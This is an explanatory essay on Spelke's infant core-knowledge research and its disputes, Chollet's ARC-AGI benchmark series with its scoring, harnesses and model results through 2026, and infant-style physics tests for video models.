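Infants can also compare larger sets, but only roughly. Whether they can tell two sets apart depends on the ratio between the numbers rather than the difference between them. Spelke and Kinzler attribute this to uncertainty that grows in proportion to the number being estimated. If estimates are typically off by 20%, a set of 10 will seem like anything from 8 to 12, and a set of 100 like anything from 80 to 120. So 10 and 20 are about as easy to tell apart as 100 and 200, but 100 and 110 are much harder to tell apart than 10 and 20, even though both pairs differ by 10.

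The smallest ratio at which people can tell two quantities apart falls with age. In one study, newborns matched 4 or 12 objects on a screen to the same number of syllables, a ratio of 3, but failed with 4 or 8, a ratio of 2. Six-month-olds can manage a ratio of 2, and adults need only 1.15 to 1.3, depending on the task. A six-month-old would need to see about 40 dots to tell them from 20, whereas an adult would need 23 to 26.

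The cracker study is puzzling because three and six also differ by a ratio of 2, so the infants should have been able to tell them apart by estimating. Spelke's explanation is that people can attend to a few things as individuals or to a whole set as a group, but not both at once, and that small numbers normally make them attend to the individuals.

Recordings of brain activity support this explanation. When Daniel Hyde and Spelke showed adults one, two or three dots, the brain response grew stronger with each additional dot, but not with a change in number as such. With 8, 16 or 24 dots, the pattern reversed. Infants showed the same two patterns. When Hyde and Justin Wood later prevented adults from attending to each dot separately, the response to changes in number appeared for small sets too.

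Spelke has long wondered whether the number system itself is approximate or whether the imprecision comes from perception or memory. Giulia Gennari and colleagues played 3-month-olds sequences of 4 or 12 tones, mostly while the infants slept, and trained a computer program to tell from their brain activity which sequence they had heard. The program also worked when the infants were awake and looking at pictures, so the brain signal wasn't specific to sound. The program could distinguish the third tone in a sequence from the seventh, but not the third from the fifth. Spelke thinks a better-designed version of the experiment might show whether infants' brains represent exact numbers.

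### What longer looking shows

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 25 commentaries on *What Babies Know*, and Spelke answered them in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024). In one of the sharpest commentaries, Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler object to the heavy reliance on looking time.

Their main complaint is that the method reduces an infant's behaviour to a single number, the total time spent looking. It usually leaves out where on the display infants look, as well as their gestures, sounds and facial expressions. When researchers do check infants' faces during an "impossible" event, they often see no sign of surprise. The method also relies on group averages, so it can show what a group tends to do but not what any particular infant knows.

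Adolph and Schmuckler add that the results can be ambiguous. Infants sometimes look longer at what is new and sometimes at what is familiar, and researchers accept either preference as evidence that infants noticed a difference.

A preference for the familiar could explain Wynn's first results without infants doing any arithmetic. In the addition test, the impossible outcome was one doll, which was also what infants had seen at the start. In the subtraction test, it was two dolls, and infants had seen two at the start. Wynn also ran an addition test in which the outcomes were two dolls and three, and infants looked longer at three. They hadn't seen three dolls before, so familiarity can't explain this result, although three dolls do give an infant more to look at.

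The objection applies less to other experiments. In a study by Shari Liu and colleagues, 3-month-olds watched an arm reach over a barrier to touch an object, which lit up. After the experimenters removed the barrier, infants looked longer if the arm still took the unnecessary detour. Another group saw the same videos, except that the object lit up before the hand touched it, and these infants showed no such preference. The movement was equally familiar to both groups, so a preference for familiar movements alone would not explain the difference. Infants seem to have expected efficiency only from someone whose action had an effect.

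Spelke replies to Adolph and Schmuckler that her conclusions don't depend on looking time alone. Studies of reaching support the findings about objects, and studies of young animals that can already walk support many of her other findings. She also denies that she attributes very much to infants, since the knowledge of objects she describes doesn't even distinguish a duck from a shoe. This seems a good defence of her claims about the object system, but it helps her claims about the social system less, because the evidence for those relies much more on how long infants look at puppets and cartoon characters.

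Adolph and Schmuckler give an example of how more detailed measurements can reveal differences between infants that an average hides. In a well-known experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed 4-month-olds a rod whose middle was behind a block. The infants treated the two visible ends as one rod when the ends moved together, but not when the rod was still. Later researchers tracked 3-month-olds' eyes and found that those who looked at the moving ends perceived a single rod, while those who looked mainly at the block or the background didn't.

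### Innate or learned very quickly

A five-month-old has been awake for well over a thousand hours, long enough to learn that a hidden box still exists. The rotating-screen experiment therefore can't show that infants are born knowing this. Spelke calls a system innate only if it works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things the system represents.

The best evidence comes from newborns and from animals whose experience researchers can control. Newborns matched numbers of syllables to numbers of objects, and they perceived a partly hidden rod as a single object, though only when it moved in rapid jumps. Newly hatched chicks can represent hidden objects even if they have lived in the dark until the test, which makes it hard to argue that they learned about objects by watching them.

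Findings in chicks may not apply to children, and the evidence is stronger for some systems than for others. Three-month-olds don't expect a person's reach to be aimed at an object rather than a place, but they quickly learn an actor's goal when given the right evidence. Spelke takes this to mean that infants start with the idea of a goal and then learn which goals people usually have.

Spelke has also had to defend her use of Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff" experiments, with which she begins her account of early perception. Gibson found that crawling infants usually refuse to cross a sheet of glass over an apparent drop, and she at first thought that avoiding a drop was innate. Adolph and Schmuckler, who like Spelke were Gibson's students, point out that Gibson later changed her mind. An infant may see depth from birth but still have to learn which drops are too big to crawl down.

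Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, raise a different objection, that calling core knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how it develops in an individual. Spelke replies partly that they demand too much, because no experimenter can rule out every influence on a living animal. She also offers a tentative explanation. Before mice open their eyes, spontaneous activity in their retinas resembles what they will later see when they move, and she suggests that similar activity before birth might simulate moving objects. Nobody has shown this, so Moore and Lewkowicz are right that an important part of the theory is missing.

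Knowing that infants have these systems by three or four months would still be useful even if they acquired some of them after birth. Children could build later knowledge on something learned in their first weeks almost as well as on something innate.

### Helpers and hinderers

The most famous replication dispute is about whether infants prefer helpful characters. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants both characters, most reached for the helper. Infants also chose the helper over a neutral character, and a neutral character over the hinderer.

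The climber bounced when it reached the top, and *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposes that infants might have liked the helper only because it appeared alongside the bouncing. Hamlin (2015) tested this explanation against social evaluation in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, and concluded that infants' preference for the helper depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

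Other laboratories had trouble finding any preference for helpers. In an earlier study by Hamlin and Wynn, in which a puppet tried to open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat that study's result and failed both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill study using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper. If 75% of infants preferred the helper in that setting, 16 or fewer out of 32 would choose it in only about one in 500 experiments.

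ManyBabies, a collaboration of laboratories that study infants, then ran the hill study with hundreds of infants at dozens of sites. Its report, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, presents the result as evidence against a preference for helpers in this setting, and concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or doesn't exist.

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 141 infants in three online experiments in which a puppet lost its ball. In the first, infants looked longer at a puppet that always returned the ball than at one that always took it. When a puppet behaved differently once in five times, the preference became unreliable or disappeared. Woo and colleagues also cite analyses that combine earlier studies and still find an overall preference for helpers, even when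 they include studies that found no preference. Such analyses can exaggerate an effect if researchers don't publish their failures, so the ManyBabies result is better evidence about the hill study, though it doesn't rule out a preference in other settings.

Spelke never counted a preference for helpers as a core system, so the failure is weaker evidence against core-knowledge theory than it would be if she had. She thinks infants may look at the helper because it finally made something happen. Hamlin disagrees, and argued in her commentary that even very young infants understand when one person is trying to benefit another.

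Some findings about objects have been hard to replicate too. Spelke acknowledges that infants don't always seem surprised when objects in a video appear to jump from place to place. She suggests that today's infants have learned from television and video calls that things on screens do jump, and notes that most of the original studies used real objects. This explanation is reasonable, but she offered it after the failed replications. Researchers could test it by showing the same event live and on video to infants who have seen very little television and very few video calls.

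### Disputes about the length of the list

Some critics think Spelke should add to her list of six core knowledge systems. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, argue that six are too few to explain how people acquire concepts. Susan Hespos and Lance Rips found that infants distinguish liquids and other non-solid substances from objects, which might require another system. Spelke replies that infants could have learned this distinction, and that tests on newborns or on animals raised under controlled conditions could settle the question. She admits that her book does not address what infants know about themselves.

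Brian Scholl questions whether these are systems of knowledge. Adults' visual systems also track objects automatically, with much the same limits, so core knowledge may just be part of perception. Spelke answers that perception can't fully explain core knowledge, because finding one's way to a place out of sight, such as home from the office, requires memory and planning.

Others doubt that the systems stay the same for life. Jenkin and Markson argue in their commentary that the social system can be revised. Liu and Xu argue that all the systems can be, because they found that preschool children, when asked questions, express beliefs that conflict with core knowledge of objects and agents. Spelke distinguishes these beliefs from the systems underneath them, much as an astronomer believes that the earth is moving but still feels as if it is standing still. This distinction makes her claim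 harder to refute, because she can always classify an apparent change in a system as a change in belief. Her claim remains testable as long as researchers measure automatic responses as well as what children say.

### Where learning starts

Spelke intended the list to describe the knowledge children use to learn other things. An infant who understands that objects are solid and people have goals can more easily learn what a cup is for or why someone is reaching for it. She thinks language plays a large part in most later learning. For example, when two toys appear in turn from behind a screen, infants of about nine months expect to find two toys there only if they hear a different word for each, as in "Look, a truck. Look, a duck."

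Core knowledge isn't enough for mathematics either. In one study, preschool activities that exercised only children's sense of approximate number didn't improve their later learning of mathematics at school. Core systems can also hinder advanced learning. Spelke and Kinzler point out that objects at the smallest scales aren't cohesive or continuous, so students of physics have to accept what the object system represents as impossible.

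The six systems are therefore a very incomplete description of an adult's abilities. Someone with only these systems could keep track of a ball that rolled behind a sofa and find the way back to a familiar room, but couldn't count out seven eggs or read a recipe.

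## ARC-AGI: core knowledge as the permitted starting point

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) used core knowledge to decide what a fair test may assume that everyone already knows, so that the test can measure how well they learn something new. He did not use it as a checklist for AGI, and it would make a poor one on its own.

### How to buy a skill

A person who plays chess very well is probably intelligent. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a good player must have learned it with a more general ability that would also work on other things. Chollet points out that this reasoning fails for a chess program, because its developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or data. They may have written the strategy themselves or trained the program on a huge number of games, and it may still be unable to learn anything else.

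Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people become equally good drivers, one after 10 lessons and the other after 40. The first seems the better learner, unless she grew up driving a tractor on a farm. A fair comparison must account for how much each person practiced, which he calls *experience*, and what each already knew, which he calls *priors*.

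Chollet says he only wants a useful definition of intelligence, and that others may also be valid. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That seems about right. An old doctor who learns slowly but diagnoses brilliantly is intelligent in an ordinary sense that Chollet's definition leaves out.

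### The formula, term by term

Chollet's formal measure looks roughly like this:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- *Value* is how much the evaluator cares about the task.
- *Skill* is the level of performance the system has to reach.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that the system still has to work out, given what it started with and the simplest method that succeeded in training.
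- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training. Repeating something it has already learned adds nothing.

Generalization difficulty is the least obvious term. A task has some generalization difficulty if the simplest rule that works in training isn't good enough afterwards. Chollet gives the example of a program that has to label points on a line. In training it learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but that rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right.

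Suppose two systems reach the same skill on one task, with value and skill both set at 1. The first starts with 10% of the solution, gets 20% from practice and faces a generalization difficulty of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second starts with 70% of the solution, built in by its developers, gets 10% from practice and faces a generalization difficulty of 0.1, so it scores 0.1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.125. Built-in knowledge lowers the score by both increasing the denominator and reducing the numerator.

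The full formula also averages over possible courses of training, so a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time scores lower. The set of tasks is also a choice. Chollet doesn't believe any intelligence can work on every possible task. He thinks human minds are broad but limited, like human bodies, which can run, swim and climb but could not survive long on Venus. For human-like AI, the relevant tasks are those that people can learn.

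Nobody can calculate this score exactly for a real system, because Chollet measures each share by the length of the shortest computer program that would do the job, and no general method can find that program. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. If a test gives everyone the same few examples and requires only knowledge that everyone has, the denominator stays roughly constant, and differences in score should reflect differences in learning.

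### What the test may take for granted

Chollet built such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1. It consists of puzzles on coloured grids, and solving them should take no knowledge beyond four kinds that he adapted from Spelke's work:

- objects hold together, continue to exist when something covers them, and affect each other by contact;
- some things act to reach goals;
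- small numbers of things can be counted, compared, added and subtracted;
- shapes have simple geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and inside and outside.

A solver needs core knowledge, such as the knowledge that objects persist, to attempt ARC-AGI, but no puzzle is designed to test for it. The puzzles use objects to present an unfamiliar rule for the solver to work out.

The list fits the infant research only loosely. Some ARC puzzles require counting up to about ten, which children have to learn. Chollet lists this as a weakness of ARC, saying that psychologists haven't settled which priors are innate and that ARC may not capture them correctly. The mismatch matters little when the test-takers are adults who can all count, but it means that "core knowledge" in ARC refers to things nearly every adult knows without specialist training.

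A bigger problem is that the people and AI systems being compared must have the same priors. Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than people have. Language models are trained on a large part of the internet, so by this rule they arguably shouldn't be tested on ARC at all. ARC avoids words, arrows and pictures of real things so that most of that training doesn't help. This works only as long as the training data doesn't include a lot of ARC puzzles.

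### One puzzle, from examples to answer

Here is a made-up puzzle, smaller than most real ones. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

```
Example 1        Example 2        Example 3        Test
2200    0000     0110    0000     3333    0000     8880    ????
0000    0000     0000    0000     0660    0660     0000    ????
0444 -> 0444     3333 -> 3333     0000 -> 0000     0022 -> ????
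0000    0000     0000    0000     0000    0000     0000    ????
0011    0000     2220    0000     0222    0000     4444    ????
```

A person would first see three coloured bars in each input grid, and then notice that two vanish and one stays. In the first two examples, the bar that stays is the longest and is in the middle row. In example 3 it is the shortest and is in the second row, so the rule can't be to keep the longest bar or the one in the middle row. In all three examples, though, the bar that stays lies between the other two. In the test grid, this rule keeps the bar made of 2s, so the answer has 0022 in the third row and zeros everywhere else.

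The solver needs to know that touching cells of one colour form an object, that the object that remains is the same one as before, and what "between" means. This knowledge comes from the object and geometry priors, and the solver works out the rule from the examples.

Keeping the bar with the highest number also fits all three examples, but on the test grid this rule wrongly keeps the 8s. A language model that receives the grid as digits might use this rule, but someone looking at colours would not, because colours have no order.

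### Three versions and the people who took them

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) has 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet kept 200 private. Each comes with about three examples, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to work out the size of the answer grid and get every cell right. In a small check, Chollet found that at least one of three high-IQ people could solve each puzzle. Ordinary people do less well, averaging 64% on the public evaluation puzzles in a later study.

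ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the grids but required longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a symbol means in that puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable. According to its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original kind.

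ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work out both and carry what it learns into harder levels.

The scoring changed too. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the system took with a human baseline:

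level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking time doesn't affect the score.

The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco and were paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true because it kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so a typical person might still fail many of the games. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out those who got stuck.

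### The scores so far

For five years, almost every system did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Chollet had expected a solver to need core knowledge built in as program code, and argued that general AI systems should have it. The big improvement in scores came instead from language models that reason at length before they answer.

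The table gives the main results. The 2020 and NVARC figures come from contests with tight limits on computing power, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3-preview, high effort | 88% | | |
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | | 3.0% | |
| 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | | 24% | |
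| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.50% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The best models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost zero to over 90% in about 14 months. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they did so in about two months.

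Results from a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 were misleading. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best system scored 12.58% on the preview, far more than any leading model scored when the full version launched. That system was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen and tried them, relying on chance to win. For the full version, ARC Prize generally accepted a level only if random play would solve it less than once in 10,000 attempts.

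People have reported much higher scores on the 25 public games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 using the company's own software. Nobody appears to have verified this independently. ARC Prize doesn't count results on public games, because a program that replays a person's moves would get 100% on them.

ARC Prize also runs a contest on the private games, in which entrants have nine hours, one graphics processor and no internet connection. The winner at the first milestone scored 1.21. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 in November. No official result above Astra's seems to have appeared. On 28 October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the September figures.

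### Astra's two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of private games. The difference came from the harness, the software through which it played.

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can write notes and keep them between moves, but it loses its reasoning after each move. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the system condenses the record when it grows too long.

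ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of them, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,100 | 98.6%, $17,300 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,700 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,200 | 98.0%, $21,300 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,800 | 96.7%, $23,500 |

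Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Memory between moves mattered more than how long the model reasoned about each one. Oddly, low effort did worse than none in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

The argument about harnesses had begun in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score as 38.3% with retained reasoning and 7.8% without. That is nearly a fivefold increase rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so OpenAI may have been comparing different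 sets of games. Chollet replied that testers could not use a harness built for the benchmark, but could use general settings available to every customer as long as they reported the settings and their cost.

This seems a reasonable line, and it makes both of Astra's scores legitimate for different comparisons. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all of them can use the Standard harness. The 99.9% is probably better for comparing it with people, because the people in San Francisco kept their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness. The only comparison that makes no sense is Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison TNW admits it published.

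In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By the benchmark's measure, it learned the games more efficiently than people did. But the cost of the 99.9% run averaged about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out the cost of computing, although he noted in 2019 that someone might reasonably want to add it.

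OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had reached the top of the benchmark. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but didn't call Astra an AGI, and noted that it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that full marks would not prove AGI. Unlike most of the real world, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 55 grid games are a very small sample of those skills.

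### Right answers from the wrong rule

Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute have studied whether models solve ARC-style puzzles the way the puzzles' designers intended. They use ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap in accuracy between GPT-4 and people. By 2025 that gap had closed, so the group started asking models to explain their answers.

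In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each puzzle, a model had to produce the answer grid and state the rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that used the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit them.

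One puzzle was like the made-up one above, except that the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated the rule correctly. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This happened to fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the rarest colours and chose the one with the second-lowest number, but still got the right answer.

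| | Grid given as numbers | Grid given as an image | Image, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | 73.0% | |

When the puzzles were given as numbers, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but the models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's rules did. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract. When the puzzles were given as images, accuracy understated that ability, because the models got nearly every answer wrong even though a substantial share of their rules were the intended ones. They often had the right rule but failed to produce the correct grid, sometimes because they got its size wrong.

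A model may state a rule other than the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked for this by comparing the stated rules with the models' answers, and the two agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined. The human data are weaker, because the original study collected people's rules only for puzzles they had solved.

Some members of the group have since helped build a much larger test. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles and used it to make 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Every puzzle has ten test grids instead of the usual one to three, so a model that relies on a shortcut is more likely to get one wrong. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right. When passing a puzzle required getting all ten grids right, every model passed fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

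These results suggest that models often have a rule that works for some versions of a puzzle but not others. If errors were independent slips, a model with a 63% chance on each grid would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. If it either knew the rule or didn't, it would get all ten right on about 63% of puzzles. The actual figure lies in between. Counting was especially hard (33% for Qwen), although number is one of Chollet's four priors.

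Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity and found that puzzles clustered more by what happens to the objects, such as moving or recolouring, than by concepts like "inside and outside". So the models had learned some general concepts, though not the ones the puzzles were built around.

All the models in these studies are much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and Mondorf and colleagues chose only models that anyone can download, so Astra may not use the same shortcuts. A false rule is also more of a handicap in a game than in a single puzzle. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that Opus had won the first level of one game in 37 actions with a mistaken idea of what clicking did. The next level depended on the real rule, and Opus never recovered. Astra finished nearly every level, so it probably understood most of the games.

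A model may still have practised on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of ARC-style puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions. ARC Prize thinks something like this has happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which referred to the right colours for ARC's digits although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. In 2019, Chollet described how systems can gain skill this way, through large amounts of training data. Mondorf and colleagues' program shows how easy it has become to produce the practice material.

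The private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones by design, which should help. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. Astra also came out after the games were public, so its score should be checked the same way.

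### Does the test measure eyesight?

People see ARC puzzles as pictures, but a language model may get a game screen as 4,096 numbers and have to work out that a 3 in one row touches the 3 below it. The model might then score low because it can't see the objects, rather than because it can't learn the rules.

Chollet and his colleagues reply that perception isn't what limits models. They cite Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on a version of one public game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, so it could evidently perceive the screen. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. The reply is only partly convincing, because the Duke harness let the model write programs to process what it had seen, which may have helped with perception as well as memory.

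Banwait tested the objection more directly by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the same game level in different forms. When the level was given as numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. When it was given as an image, the model finished in 12 to 24. When the model also had a description of the layout and could write programs, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person. This was a single trial on an easy opening level, so it shows that the format can matter a great deal, but not how often it does.

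Banwait's own system has a component that describes the objects on the screen to the model. On the public games, the system's efficiency score was 59.4% without that description and 63.5% with it. If perception were the main obstacle, the description should have helped more. In the study by Beger and colleagues, models did far better with numbers than with images, so turning numbers into pictures does not always help.

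The objection was a good reason for caution when models scored below 1%, but it matters much less now that Astra has scored 99.9% on the same games.

### Moving the goal

In 2019, Chollet argued that critics of AI, who have a reputation for changing the standard whenever a machine meets it, were usually right. The writer Pamela McCorduck had described how each success brought "a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". Chollet agreed with the critics because playing chess was never the goal. He thought the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote the chess program, and that people mistook the program for the process that made it.

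ARC-AGI makes the charge harder to dismiss, because its makers replace the test as machines catch up. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who look for tasks that machines still can't do will find them for as long as any exist, however capable the machines are overall. ARC Prize acknowledges that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and human-level intelligence, which it calls "definitionally a moving target".

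In Chollet's defence, his idea of intelligence as efficient learning has hardly changed since 2019, even though the tests have. He had already written in 2019 that fixed puzzles were too limited and that an interactive test would be better, so the change to games wasn't an improvised response to high scores. One adjustment even made the test easier. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that the human baseline was the second-best of ten players, whereas the revised report of April 2026 uses the median of those who completed the level.

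The defence works if passing ARC isn't conclusive evidence of AGI. Failing at tasks most people find easy is good evidence that a system isn't yet an AGI, but passing only removes that evidence. The series would then end when designers could no longer find tasks that were easy for people and hard for machines.

ARC Prize's plans may not fit that rule. After Astra's result, it said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. Few people are very good at open-ended innovation, and most can't do recursive self-improvement at all. A test of these abilities might be extremely useful, but a machine that failed it could still match an ordinary human, and it would then be fair to accuse ARC Prize of moving the goal.

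## Infant experiments turned into tests for machines

ARC-AGI assumes that a solver has core knowledge and tests what it can do with that knowledge. Other researchers have tested for core knowledge itself by adapting psychologists' experiments on infants. Because a machine has no gaze to measure, they first had to find a substitute for looking time.

### From looking time to prediction error

Most of these tests use pairs of clips that are identical except that one shows something impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and stops there, and then the screen drops. In the first clip the ball is there, and in the second it has vanished. An infant who knows that hidden objects still exist should look longer at the second clip.

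For a model that predicts video, the substitute for looking time is prediction error. The researcher shows the model everything up to the moment the screen drops, has it predict the next frame, and measures how far the prediction is from the real frame. Suppose the model describes a frame with three numbers and predicts 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The real frame with the ball comes out as 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, so the errors are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the average is 0.07. The frame without the ball comes out as 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, and the average error is 0.30. The score for the pair is

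error on the impossible clip − error on the possible clip = 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23

A positive score counts as a correct answer. Researchers call the error "surprise", but it is only a distance between two lists of numbers.

Multimodal language models take in images or video as well as text, and they answer in words. Researchers therefore show them two clips and ask which is impossible, or show them one clip and ask whether it could really happen.

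A model that guesses will be right 50% of the time, because there are only two possible answers. But a model could beat 50% without knowing anything about objects if the impossible clips had something else in common. An empty stage is probably easier to predict than one with a ball on it, for example. Designers can prevent this by using four clips:

| Before the screen drops | Ending: a ball | Ending: an empty stage |
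|---|---|---|
| A ball rolls behind the screen | Possible | Impossible |
| Nothing rolls behind the screen | Impossible | Possible |

A model that always had a lower error for the empty stage would get the bottom row right and the top row wrong, so it would still score 50%. To get both rows right, a model has to use what happened before the screen dropped.

### The early benchmarks

In the late 2010s, Ronan Riochet, Emmanuel Dupoux and colleagues used this method to build IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It tests whether a model expects objects to continue existing, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) notes that the official training clips show only possible events, which are all that infants normally see. Models that predicted every pixel of the next frame did poorly.

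Some researchers responded by building knowledge of objects into their models. In 2019 a team that included Spelke created ADEPT, which represented a scene as a set of roughly described objects and predicted how they should move. The team then compared the model's surprise with people's. DeepMind's PLATO (2022) learned from video what to expect, but its developers gave it outlines marking each object. It did better than similar models that treated the image as a whole, which gave some support to the idea that a learner needs to start with objects. The PLATO team also released Physical Concepts, a set of test clips that other researchers still use.

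The Baby Intuitions Benchmark (2021) instead tested knowledge of agents, using animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. In some tests, which resembled Woodward's experiment with the reaching hand, a shape repeatedly went to one of two objects, and then the objects swapped places. A system was supposed to predict that the shape would go to the same object in its new location. The neural networks tested in the paper did poorly.

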